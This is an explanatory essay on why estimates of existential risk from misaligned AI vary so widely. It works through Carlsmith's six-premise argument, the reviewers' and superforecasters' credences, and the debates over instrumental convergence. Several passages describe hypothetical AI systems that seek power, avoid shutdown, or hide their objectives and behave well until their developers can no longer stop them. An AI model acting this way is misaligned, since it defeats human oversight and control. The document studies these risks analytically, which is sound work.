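# Why estimates of risk from misaligned AI differ so widely: how beliefs about timelines, takeoff speed and correction combine

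## A risk estimate as a chain of premises

Existential risk from misaligned AI is the possibility that AI systems will pursue objectives their makers never intended and permanently take control from humanity. An existential catastrophe is usually defined as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would qualify, and most writers on the subject think a permanent loss of control to machines would too. Researchers, forecasters and philosophers have estimated the chance that misaligned AI causes such a catastrophe at anywhere from near zero to over 90%, often after reading the same arguments.

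Much of a gap that wide can come from moderate differences over many smaller questions rather than one large disagreement. These include when advanced AI arrives, how abruptly, how hard it is to control and how well people would respond. Splitting an estimate into parts makes these differences visible. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a long report that is the standard example, split the worry into six premises, attached a probability to each and multiplied them. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and left in late 2025 for the AI company Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude.

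### The terms

An AI is aligned, roughly, if it behaves as its designers intend, but not every failure to do so is misalignment. In a 2022 talk, Carlsmith compared an employee who gives a bad presentation with one who cleverly steals the company's money. Misaligned behaviour is unintended behaviour that, like the theft, comes from a problem with the system's objectives rather than a lack of competence. The behaviour that matters most here is seeking power. Money, computing resources and not being switched off are useful for almost any objective, so a capable planner with the wrong objective may have a reason to pursue them. Most of the worry depends on this hypothesis about how such systems would behave.

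Carlsmith calls the systems in question APS systems, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans to pursue objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model covers the effects of gaining or losing power over people. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the game. The bar is lower than "superintelligence" or even "human-level AI", since an APS system could be mediocre at most things. Several narrow systems that together do the strategic planning of a chief executive would also count as an APS system.

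Timelines are beliefs about when people will build AI of a given level of capability. Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A discontinuity is a sudden jump in capability, with few intermediate systems to learn from. Progress can be very fast without being discontinuous if it follows past trends. A decisive strategic advantage is enough power for one actor, human or AI, to overcome all opposition. Many stories of AI catastrophe include a discontinuity and a decisive advantage, but Carlsmith's argument requires neither. Many misaligned systems of similar strength could together leave humans powerless, just as humans leave chimpanzees powerless even though no single person or government rules the world.

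A warning shot is a harmful but survivable AI failure that could prompt a response, such as an early system lying to its operators or taking resources without permission. Correction is the next step, in which people notice that a deployed system is misaligned and stop or repair it before they lose control. How likely that is depends partly on civilizational competence, meaning how well governments, companies and researchers would handle the problem. History gives mixed evidence. Carlsmith points out that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about climate change in the 1980s, and that the problem was still getting worse when he wrote. But he also notes that countries have held back from human cloning, and that nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950.

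### Why the multiplication works

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. A conditional credence is the probability they assign to it on the supposition that certain other claims are true. For three claims A, B and C, the chain rule of probability is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This holds for any claims, as long as the earlier ones have some chance of all being true. P(B given A) is the share of A's probability in which B also holds, or P(A and B) divided by P(A), so multiplying it by P(A) gives P(A and B). Repeating the step adds C and any further claims. The claims don't have to be independent, and one doesn't have to cause another. They can be taken in any order, although some orders are much easier to think through.

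Multiplying unconditional probabilities, P(A) × P(B) × P(C), is different from multiplying conditional ones. Barring coincidences, it gives the right answer only when the claims are independent. A made-up case from Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) can show the error. Suppose someone is 80% confident that GPT-6, which did not exist in 2023, will be "scary smart". They put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their overall credence in catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%. Multiplying the two unconditional probabilities, 0.8 × 0.42, gives about a 34% chance that GPT-6 is scary smart and catastrophe occurs, but the correct figure is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

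By the chain rule, the chance that GPT-6 is scary smart and that catastrophe follows is 80% × 50%, or 40%. Multiplying the two unconditional figures would give 80% × 42%, or about 34%, which is too low because the 42% includes futures in which GPT-6 disappoints, and the first factor has already excluded those. With two claims, the error is six percentage points. In a longer chain of claims that support one another, it can remove most of the estimate. If the claims count against one another, the product is too high instead.

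Multiplying the probabilities in a chain of premises is valid if each probability is conditional on all the premises before it. Critics of the method doubt that people can estimate such probabilities reliably.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith chose 2070 as the date for his argument so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see it confirmed or refuted. He assessed each premise assuming that all the earlier ones were true.

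| Premise (by 2070) | Credence, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty: aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
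| 4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways, doing over $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment: this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe: that loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounds the result to about 5%. No single premise accounts for most of the reduction, and even the lowest credence in the list, 40%, does not seem dismissive.

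He based the first figure, 65%, on his own forecast of AI progress, which was informed by research at Open Philanthropy and by expert opinion. He could imagine going somewhat lower, but he thought anything under 10% would be oddly confident.

"Incentives" in the second premise has a broad meaning. If people want tables and the only cheap tables are made of flammable wood, then there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if nobody wants them to be flammable. In the same way, developers might end up with planning, strategically aware systems because those are the cheapest way to get something else they want. Carlsmith mostly expects, though, that people will want such systems because they are useful. He gives the other 20% to futures in which collections of specialised tools do the work instead.

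The third premise compares the difficulty of building aligned systems with that of building misaligned ones that people would still deploy. Alignment could be hard in absolute terms and the premise still be false, if misaligned systems were so obviously bad that nobody would deploy them. A system counts as aligned if it never seeks power against its makers' wishes in the situations it actually encounters, even if it would do so in others. Carlsmith thought it very difficult to build a system that would behave well in every physically possible situation, but found it much harder to judge how difficult this practical standard would be to meet. Training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and ordinary testing should expose many problems unless the system is successfully hiding them. Because of these doubts, he put the premise's probability no higher than 40%.

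The fourth premise sets a threshold of a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expected a good number of warning shots before failures on that scale, so the premise can only come true if people respond to them inadequately. He still gave it 65%, because the earlier premises imply that many actors, some of them careless, would by then have access to tempting but misaligned systems, and because he was pessimistic about international coordination. A trillion dollars of damage is very far from the end of human control, which the fifth premise requires, and the world might respond effectively at that point, particularly if takeoff is slow. He gave the sixth premise 95% and said he hadn't thought about it very much.

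The risk estimate is higher for someone who already accepts part of the chain. On Carlsmith's numbers, a person who became certain of the first three premises, and learned nothing else, should put the risk at 65% × 40% × 95%, or about 25%. If misaligned power-seeking had already caused a trillion dollars of damage, the estimate would be 38%. Two people can therefore agree on every conditional credence and still give very different risk estimates, because one of them takes the early premises as settled.

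By Carlsmith's own account, the 5% is very imprecise. When he used low-end and high-end guesses for the six premises, the total ranged from about 0.1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. The 5% is also a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070, since a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. The estimate excludes catastrophes that don't involve misaligned power-seeking, such as a dictator deliberately using obedient AI.

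In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note to the report putting his estimate at over 10%. *Predictable updating about AI risk* explains why. If the chance of APS systems by 2070 is 65% and the chance of catastrophe is 5%, then the chance of catastrophe given such systems is only about 8%. Carlsmith tried to imagine facing machines that outstrip humans in science, strategy and persuasion, and concluded that he would be much more scared than an 8% chance would warrant. Each of the six credences had seemed reasonable to him as he wrote it down, but he saw the problem when he considered the conditional probability they implied, which he had never stated.

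### Three things called correlation

Writers on AI risk often call the premises "correlated". The word can mean three different things, and an argument that is sound for one meaning can fail for another.

The events in a risk estimate can affect one another. If AI companies automate their own research and capabilities climb very quickly, less time is left between the first alarming failure and the arrival of systems that nobody can stop. Fast takeoff would therefore make correction harder, whether or not anyone had estimated the probability of either.

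One person's credence in a premise can also depend on the other premises. In an appendix to his report, Carlsmith compresses the argument into three premises and leaves out the one about incentives, and his credence in alignment difficulty drops from 40% to 35%. He reasons that without strong incentives, a misaligned system is less likely to look attractive to deploy. Together with his 80% on incentives, the two figures imply that he would give alignment difficulty only about 15% if the incentives were weak (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%). The chain rule requires each credence to be conditional on the earlier premises, and a person can get this wrong. Carlsmith warns that it may be hard to imagine what one would believe after learning that the earlier premises were true, so people treat the premises as less connected than they are. To estimate the fifth premise, for example, one has to picture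 a world that has already had warnings and failed to act on them, and then ask how well that world, rather than our own, would cope.

Lastly, people who give a high number on one premise may also tend to give high numbers on the others, which widens the disagreement about the total. Suppose one person gives 80% for each of three premises and another gives 20%, with each number conditional on the earlier premises being true. Their totals are 51% and 0.8%. If they swapped answers on the middle premise, their totals would be about 13% and 3%. Each premise would still have one answer of 80% and one of 20%, but the gap between the totals would shrink from about 50 percentage points to about 10.

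A pattern of that kind describes the people answering, and it can have several causes. They may have noticed a real connection, such as the one between takeoff speed and correction, they may share a temperament, or they may have picked up the whole set of answers from the same circle of people. Carlsmith, for example, wrote that his friends and colleagues were heavily selected for being concerned about AI, and that he expected this to influence his thinking in ways he could not easily correct for.

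## How the same six premises give totals from near zero to over 77%

Open Philanthropy asked a range of readers to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities for its six premises. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains twelve of the reviews and a spreadsheet of the answers. Carlsmith posted ten of them in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT's release. He added one by the forecaster Eli Lifland in October 2022 and one by the philosopher Ben Levinstein in July 2023. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public in that form.

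The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest total, 0.00002%, or one in five million. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long worried about misaligned AI, gave the highest, over 77%. In the table below, the "Product" column shows each person's answers multiplied together. The last column shows the total each person stated, which they didn't have to calculate from the premises.

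| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99% (?) | 50% | blank | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% (?) | – | under 0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
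| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | blank | 1.7% (five premises) | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| *Carlsmith, 2021* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
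| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% (given timelines only) | 95% for all the remaining steps together | – | – | 77% | over 77% |

The question marks are there because Anonymous 2, an academic computer scientist, may have meant "over 0.99%" on timelines and may have misread the catastrophe premise. Soares's answers can't be compared with the others premise by premise because he didn't use the six premises. He gave 85% for timelines, 95% for something like alignment difficulty and 95% for catastrophe after that. Lifland's 30% covers only the route Carlsmith describes, and he put existential catastrophe involving AI by any route at 35–40%.

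### Where the gaps come from

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, gave the same probabilities as Carlsmith for incentives (80%), alignment difficulty (40%) and high-impact failures (65%), but his total was 0.5%, about a tenth of Carlsmith's 5%. The difference comes from the other three premises. Carlsmith's probability was 2.6 times as high for timelines (65% against 25%), twice as high for disempowerment (40% against 20%) and 1.9 times as high for catastrophe (95% against 50%). Multiplied together, these differences make his total about 9.9 times as high.

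The gap is much larger between Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, who now leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to about 44%, which is 84 times Aschenbrenner's product, even though their answers on any single premise differ by at most a factor of 4.75.

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so each premise's share of the gap can be measured as the logarithm of its ratio divided by the logarithm of the overall ratio. For disempowerment, that is log 4.75 ÷ log 84, or about 35%.

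| Premise | Kokotajlo | Aschenbrenner | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 77% | 25% | 3.08 | 25% |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% | 1.13 | 3% |
| Alignment difficulty | 75% | 40% | 1.88 | 14% |
| High-impact failures | 90% | 65% | 1.38 | 7% |
| Disempowerment | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 35% |
| Catastrophe | 98% | 50% | 1.96 | 15% |
| All six | 44% | 0.5% | 84 | 100% |

(The shares add up to 99% because of rounding.)

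If we counted percentage points instead, the answer would depend on the order in which the premises change. If Aschenbrenner adopted Kokotajlo's 95% on disempowerment and changed nothing else, his product would go from 0.5% to 2.5%. If he had already adopted Kokotajlo's other five answers, the same change would take him from 9% to 44%. On a logarithmic scale the change has the same size in both cases, because it multiplies the product by 4.75 each time.

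The two men disagree most about disempowerment, but if they agreed on it completely, their totals would still differ about 18-fold. Each would have to change his mind about several separate premises before their totals came close.

Kokotajlo's actual estimate was 65%, about 21 points higher than the product of his answers to the six premises. If nearly all of that risk comes from APS systems, then 65% overall and 77% for timelines imply about an 84% chance of catastrophe once such systems can be built. His answers to the other five premises multiply to only 57%. In his review, he raised the worry that splitting a risk into stages makes the total too low.

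### What some of them have said since

These estimates are old, and some of the people who made them have since revised their views. Carlsmith went above 10% in May 2022. Kokotajlo's review gave 2030 as his median for timelines, and in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, he argued that superintelligence is probably only a few years away. Hamamoto (2026), in *Don't misread what the 70% means*, a column on a company website, discusses another interview, in which Kokotajlo put the chance of things going horribly wrong at 70%. That looks close to his old 65%, but it is a second-hand report of a looser claim, so it is weak evidence about whether his estimate has changed.

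Lifland now works with Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project. In 2026 the group revised its estimate of how quickly AI "time horizons" double, which is one of the inputs to its timelines forecasts. A time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Both men had put the doubling time at about 5.5 months. Kokotajlo cut his figure to 4 months and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Lifland would probably now give more than his earlier 65% for APS systems by 2070.

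Aschenbrenner's timelines answer has probably aged worst. He gave a 25% chance of APS systems by 2070, but he later wrote *Situational Awareness*, and the AI Prophecy Index, a website that tracks public forecasts about AI, describes him as focused on near-term AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). Raising his timelines answer to 100% while keeping his other five answers would only bring his total to about 2%. He might change those answers too, since an earlier arrival could leave people less time to correct mistakes.

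### Near-zero totals and similar totals

Thorstad's total is about 230,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's original one, and nearly all of the difference comes from two answers. Thorstad gave 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment. Carlsmith gave 40% for each, which is 400 and 80 times higher. If Thorstad had also given 40% for both, his total would have been 0.7%, which would not have stood out among the other reviewers' totals. He gave a slightly higher probability than Carlsmith on timelines.

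Some readers found numbers this low ridiculous. One of them, commenting on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, accepted extreme credences in principle but suggested being more hesitant about very low ones than very high ones when they are factors in a conjunction. The arithmetic supports this. Raising a 40% premise to 100%, the highest possible answer, multiplies the total by only 2.5. Lowering it to 0.1% divides the total by 400, and still lower answers can shrink it without limit. A single overconfident "no" can therefore outweigh every other answer in the chain. Thorstad may still be right, but his total is only as reliable as those two answers.

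Reviewers with very different views can also reach similar totals. David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, and Anonymous 1, a software engineer on an AI research team, both stated 2%. Wallace put the chance of APS systems by 2070 at only 10%, but he gave high-impact failures 95% and disempowerment 75% if the earlier premises held. The engineer was more confident than Kokotajlo about both timelines and alignment difficulty, and reached 2% mainly by giving high-impact failures a 10% chance, because of optimism about warning shots.

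New evidence about timelines could change Wallace's estimate far more than the engineer's. If both became certain that APS systems will be possible by 2070 and kept their other answers the same, Wallace's estimate of the chance of permanent human disempowerment would rise from 1.7% to 17%, and the engineer's from 3.2% to 3.6%. Carlsmith's original answers, with the same change, give about half of Wallace's 17%. Wallace's stated total is lower than Carlsmith's only because he is more doubtful that APS systems will be possible by 2070.

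### Why totals spread more than answers

Let p₁ to p₆ be one person's answers and P their product, so that log P is the sum of the six logarithms. Variance measures how widely a quantity is spread across a group of people. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariances:

Var(log P) = Σ Var(log pᵢ) + 2 Σ Cov(log pᵢ, log pⱼ)

The last sum runs over every pair of premises. A covariance is positive if people who give higher answers on one premise also tend to give higher answers on the other, and negative if they tend to give lower ones. Even if answers to different premises were unrelated, the totals would spread more than the answers to any single premise, because six variances add up. Positive covariances increase that spread.

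Six premises form fifteen pairs, so even weak correlations matter. If the logarithm of each premise's probability has variance v and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their sum is 6v + 30rv, or 6v(1 + 5r). A correlation of 0.2 between each pair doubles the variance compared with uncorrelated premises.

Eight reviewers other than Thorstad gave a figure for all six premises. The variances of the natural logarithms of their answers add up to about 1.5 across the six premises, and the covariance term adds another 1.5, for a total variance of 3.0. So about half of the variation in their totals arises because reviewers who gave higher figures for one premise tended to give higher figures for others. One standard deviation in their totals is a factor of about 5.7, and it would be about 3.4 if the covariances were zero. Including Thorstad raises the total variance to 19, with 57% of it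 from covariances, but these figures mostly reflect his answers.

Rank correlations measure whether reviewers who gave higher figures for one premise also tended to give higher figures for another. A correlation of 1 means the reviewers fall in the same order on both premises, 0 means there is no relationship, and −1 means the order is reversed. Ten reviewers gave usable figures. Soares and Anonymous 2 are excluded, as is Wallace for the catastrophe premise.

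| Alignment difficulty compared with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Disempowerment | 0.83 |
| Timelines | 0.60 |
| Incentives | 0.22 |
| High-impact failures | 0.10 |
| Catastrophe (nine reviewers) | 0.07 |

The arithmetic doesn't force the link with disempowerment. Each reviewer estimated disempowerment on the assumption that alignment had already proved difficult, so reviewers who doubted that premise could still have given disempowerment a high probability, but most didn't. Not all the answers move together. Timelines and high-impact failures have a correlation of −0.35, largely because of Wallace and Anonymous 1.

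These correlations describe only ten people, which is far too few to put much weight on them. Leaving out Anonymous 1 raises the correlation between alignment difficulty and high-impact failures from 0.10 to 0.51. Leaving out Thorstad raises the correlation with timelines from 0.60 to 0.88. The correlation with disempowerment changes less, and is 0.76 without Thorstad. Even in a random sample of ten, an observed correlation of 0.60 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly zero to 0.9. This sample was not random, because Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask and those people agreed to work through a long report on AI risk.

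### The superforecasters

A separate group of 21 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events, answered the same questions. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes how the company Good Judgment had them review Carlsmith's report, with funding from Open Philanthropy. Good Judgment classed ten of them as AI experts. They gave their first answers alone in September 2022. The company then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another and change their minds, and other superforecasters joined in. After a last round of updates in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

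| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | 21 superforecasters working alone, September 2022 (medians) | Larger group after discussion, May 2023 (medians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the column | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
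| Stated total | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The May 2023 group was more pessimistic than Carlsmith about timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty. Multiplying its medians for those premises gives a 42% chance that people will be able to build APS systems, have strong incentives to do so and find alignment hard, compared with 21% on his numbers. The group was far more optimistic about what happens next. If those three premises hold, his answers imply a 25% chance of existential catastrophe, while the group's imply 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his figure. The group's total is low because its members expected people to contain dangerous AI, and many also doubted that losing control to it would be an existential catastrophe.

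The medians don't show how much members of the group disagreed. In the September 2022 round, two superforecasters both put alignment difficulty at 100%. One put high-impact failures at 0.001% and stated a total of 0.000002%, while the other put them at 100% and stated a total of 12%.

The stated total for May 2023, 1%, is almost five times the product of the six medians. This gap could arise without any error, because the median of forecasters' individual products is generally not the product of their medians. Suppose three forecasters each give probabilities for two premises. Ana answers 90% and 20%, Raj answers 20% and 90%, and Chloe answers 20% and 20%. The median is 20% on each premise, so the product of the medians is 4%. But the forecasters' totals are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%. If Chloe changes both of her answers to 90%, the product of the medians rises to 81%, while the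 median total stays at 18%.

The median total can be lower or higher than the product of the medians, and both happened in this project. In September 2022, the median total (0.3%) was lower than the product (0.9%). By May 2023, the product had fallen and the median total had risen above it.

Some superforecasters also stated totals that didn't match their own answers on the premises. In the first round, one person's answers multiply to 0.4%, but they stated a total of 15%. Another's multiply to 0.007%, but they stated 5%. Only group medians are available for May 2023, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 0.2% and 1% comes from such inconsistencies and how much from multiplying medians. The 1% better summarizes what the group believed about the total, because the forecasters were asked for that number directly, while 0.2% may not be anyone's estimate.

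Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' view. The arguments in the written reviews hadn't persuaded him much, and he had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people worry less than he does. He also wasn't sure how far to trust superforecasters on questions decades away, where their record is less proven. But he accepted that if higher numbers from them would have made him more confident, lower ones had to make him at least a little less confident. He was least willing to defer on the catastrophe premise, which he considers largely a question of ethics. That is reasonable, but using his 95% for that premise instead of their 40% only raises the product of their medians from 0.2% to 0.5%.

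Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters to estimate the risk assuming AGI exists by 2070. They gave a 6% chance that loss of control over it will have driven humanity extinct or drastically curtailed its future potential by 2200. The 1% is unconditional, so it is fairer to compare the 6% with their chance of catastrophe given APS systems, which is about 1.25% (1% ÷ 80%).

That still leaves an almost fivefold gap. The 6% question allows an extra 130 years for the catastrophe to happen. It also assumes that AGI is built, and the group evidently thought AGI harder to build than APS systems, since it gave AGI only a 40% chance by 2070. Carlsmith notes that 40% for AGI and 80% for APS systems are compatible because the definitions differ, but he leaves open whether the definitions justify so large a difference. The 6% question also wasn't split into premises, which may have led the forecasters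 to give a higher number. Because the questions differ in date, type of AI and form, we can't tell from the answers how much of the gap each difference explains.

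## The case for low totals: catastrophe needs many things to go wrong

Most of the premises in Carlsmith's chain describe something that has to go wrong before misaligned AI can cause an existential catastrophe. Someone with real doubts about each of them will reach a low total, even if they aren't confident that any particular step will go well.

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, guessed that Carlsmith was approaching the problem from an angle quite foreign to Soares. Carlsmith's own explanation was that he gave more weight than Soares to the better possibilities on many questions, and that these differences added up. Alignment might be fairly easy. Takeoff might be gradual, and a decisive strategic advantage hard to get. Companies might mostly build systems that don't plan. People might respond competently, or with the excessive caution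 they have shown towards nuclear power, which could help here. Some concept central to the debate might also be confused.

Suppose catastrophe happens only if five safeguards all fail, and each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed. The chance of catastrophe is then about 3%. Even if each safeguard has a 60% chance of failing, the total is only about 8%. How reliable these figures are depends on the reasons for doubting that each safeguard would fail.

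### Does a wrong objective lead to power-seeking?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, found the instrumental convergence hypothesis the least convincing part of Carlsmith's report. The hypothesis is that capable systems will tend to seek power because it helps with most goals. In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel accepted an abstract version, that the best strategy for the vast majority of possible objectives would involve gaining power in harmful ways. But he doubted Carlsmith's prediction that a real system whose objectives lead it to misbehave at all will, by default, also seek power.

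Garfinkel imagined people training a system to avoid both violence and doors marked "FIRE EXIT". They penalise anything close to violence, but the training building has only one fire exit, so the system learns to avoid only that door. In a new building it uses the fire exits but still harms nobody. The system is misaligned, but its mistake gives it no reason to seek power.

He also described a toy car that can keep its engine off or turn it on and drive. Almost any goal concerning the car's path requires the engine, but if trainers penalise turning it on, the car will soon learn to keep it off. Giving the car a thousand possible speeds instead of ten makes the engine useful for far more goals, but doesn't make it harder to train the car to keep the engine off. Garfinkel acknowledged that this was the simplest possible case, and that the car doesn't plan.

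He thought that talk of "objectives" makes safe behaviour sound harder to produce than it is. His example was a couch potato, who plans and understands what power is but threatens nobody. Carlsmith replied that a couch potato would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars, and that the systems in question would outperform the best humans at tasks such as science and strategy. But he conceded that some excellent scientists are rather like couch potatoes, so greater ability may not bring much more ambition.

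Garfinkel's broader argument is that a helpful assistant is a long way from a world conqueror. If a system learns in small steps, it would have to make clumsy attempts at conquest along the way, and people would have to keep rewarding worse and worse behaviour. In his analogy, crashing is a natural way for a plane to fail, but no sensible process for making trousers produces ones that explode. He left open whether an AI that kills everyone would be more like the crashing plane or the exploding trousers.

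Carlsmith mainly worries that training could reward good behaviour that comes from a bad motive, even if nobody rewards visibly bad behaviour. For example, training a system to do science might give it the objective of learning as much as possible. If it can plan, it may work out that its developers would stop it from seizing resources for research, and behave well until they no longer can. Garfinkel partly allowed for this, since he thought planning could hide the intermediate steps that people would otherwise notice. Carlsmith called it a fairly specific story and said he would feel much better if he knew it would never happen. Much of their disagreement depends on how likely this kind of deception is.

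### Thorstad's demand for a positive argument

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims. "Goal Realization" is the claim that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue power. "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" is the claim that they would pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but its defenders mostly argue for the first. Thorstad illustrates the difference with money, which would help him achieve many of his goals. He still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

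Some misalignment wouldn't surprise him. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. But he wants a reason to expect objectives so badly wrong that the system would accept the loss of human control to achieve them.

Some researchers have tried to supply one with mathematics. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known result in 2021, and they define an agent's power in a state *s* as:

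Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in the current state, and V* is the value of the best strategy from there, including R(s). E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Power here means an agent's ability to do well at whatever goal it has. Turner and colleagues proved that, under most ways of shuffling rewards among states, having more options gives an agent at least as much power. They also proved that keeping options open tends to be the best strategy.

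For example, suppose a patient agent can either shut down for good or enter a room and settle in any of three states. If the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 are assigned to these four outcomes in every possible order, shutdown gets the top reward in a quarter of the orders. In the other three quarters, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown.

Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and the room still has three, the top reward falls in Dreamland in 97% of the orders. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to go there and stay, which would give developers an easy fix. A defender could answer that a clever agent would see that the dream states are much alike and wouldn't care how many there are, but that would also make the number of states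 a poor guide to how the agent would treat shutdown.

Counting possible value functions also leaves out where values come from. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more ways to shuffle his values so that they favour crime, but that doesn't mean he is decent by luck. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) raises a related objection to theorems that assume almost nothing about a system's designers. We want to know what will happen given the choices those designers make.

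These are good objections to the theorems, but they don't justify Thorstad's 0.1% for alignment difficulty. A claim can be fairly likely even if nobody has proved it. To support a probability near zero, we would need some further reason to think catastrophic power-seeking is improbable.

Thorstad does offer one, which is that language models already understand a good deal of morality. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a machine told to cure cancer quickly that gives everyone tumours so it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was far from the best available, whether it would do this, and it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad's 2024 paper describes a "wise fool" problem in arguments that treat an AI as clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why it shouldn't.

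This is good evidence against Russell's over-literal machine but much weaker evidence against Carlsmith's deceptive one, because a system hiding its objectives would need to understand morality well enough to know what to hide. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is also weak evidence of how an agent would act during a long task. In an earlier paper, Thorstad distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation and says that anyone who expects the motivation to be missing has to argue for this view. That is fair, but anyone who puts the risk near zero also has to argue that the motivation will be present.

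### Easy alignment and the evolution analogy

Pessimists often compare training an AI with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but, as Soares points out, humans invented condoms. Selecting for an outcome needn't produce a creature that aims at it, so training a system for good behaviour may not make it aim at good behaviour. Humans also seek power, which seems to support instrumental convergence.

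Garfinkel thinks human power-seeking is weak evidence for instrumental convergence. Evolution often rewarded violence, so we would expect humans to seek power whether or not instrumental convergence is true. He cites, from memory, high-end estimates of violent death in prehistory which imply that the average person who had children may have committed about a quarter of a murder. AI developers would almost never reward a murder, and could regularly reward a system for letting people switch it off. He is also somewhat reassured that, despite this history, most people won't seriously consider many violent acts.

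The other half of the analogy is harder to dismiss, because what a creature wants does differ from what selection favours. But evolution had no designer trying to close that gap, and Carlsmith doesn't consider the example especially strong evidence about what happens when intelligent designers do try.

Carlsmith therefore gives some probability to systems that "just do what you train them to do". This would require that training not tend to create hidden long-term objectives, and that developers could find ways to discourage dangerous power-seeking without much difficulty. The objectives could still be imperfect in other ways, so this is much less demanding than getting a machine to share human values. He calls this possibility one of his main sources of optimism.

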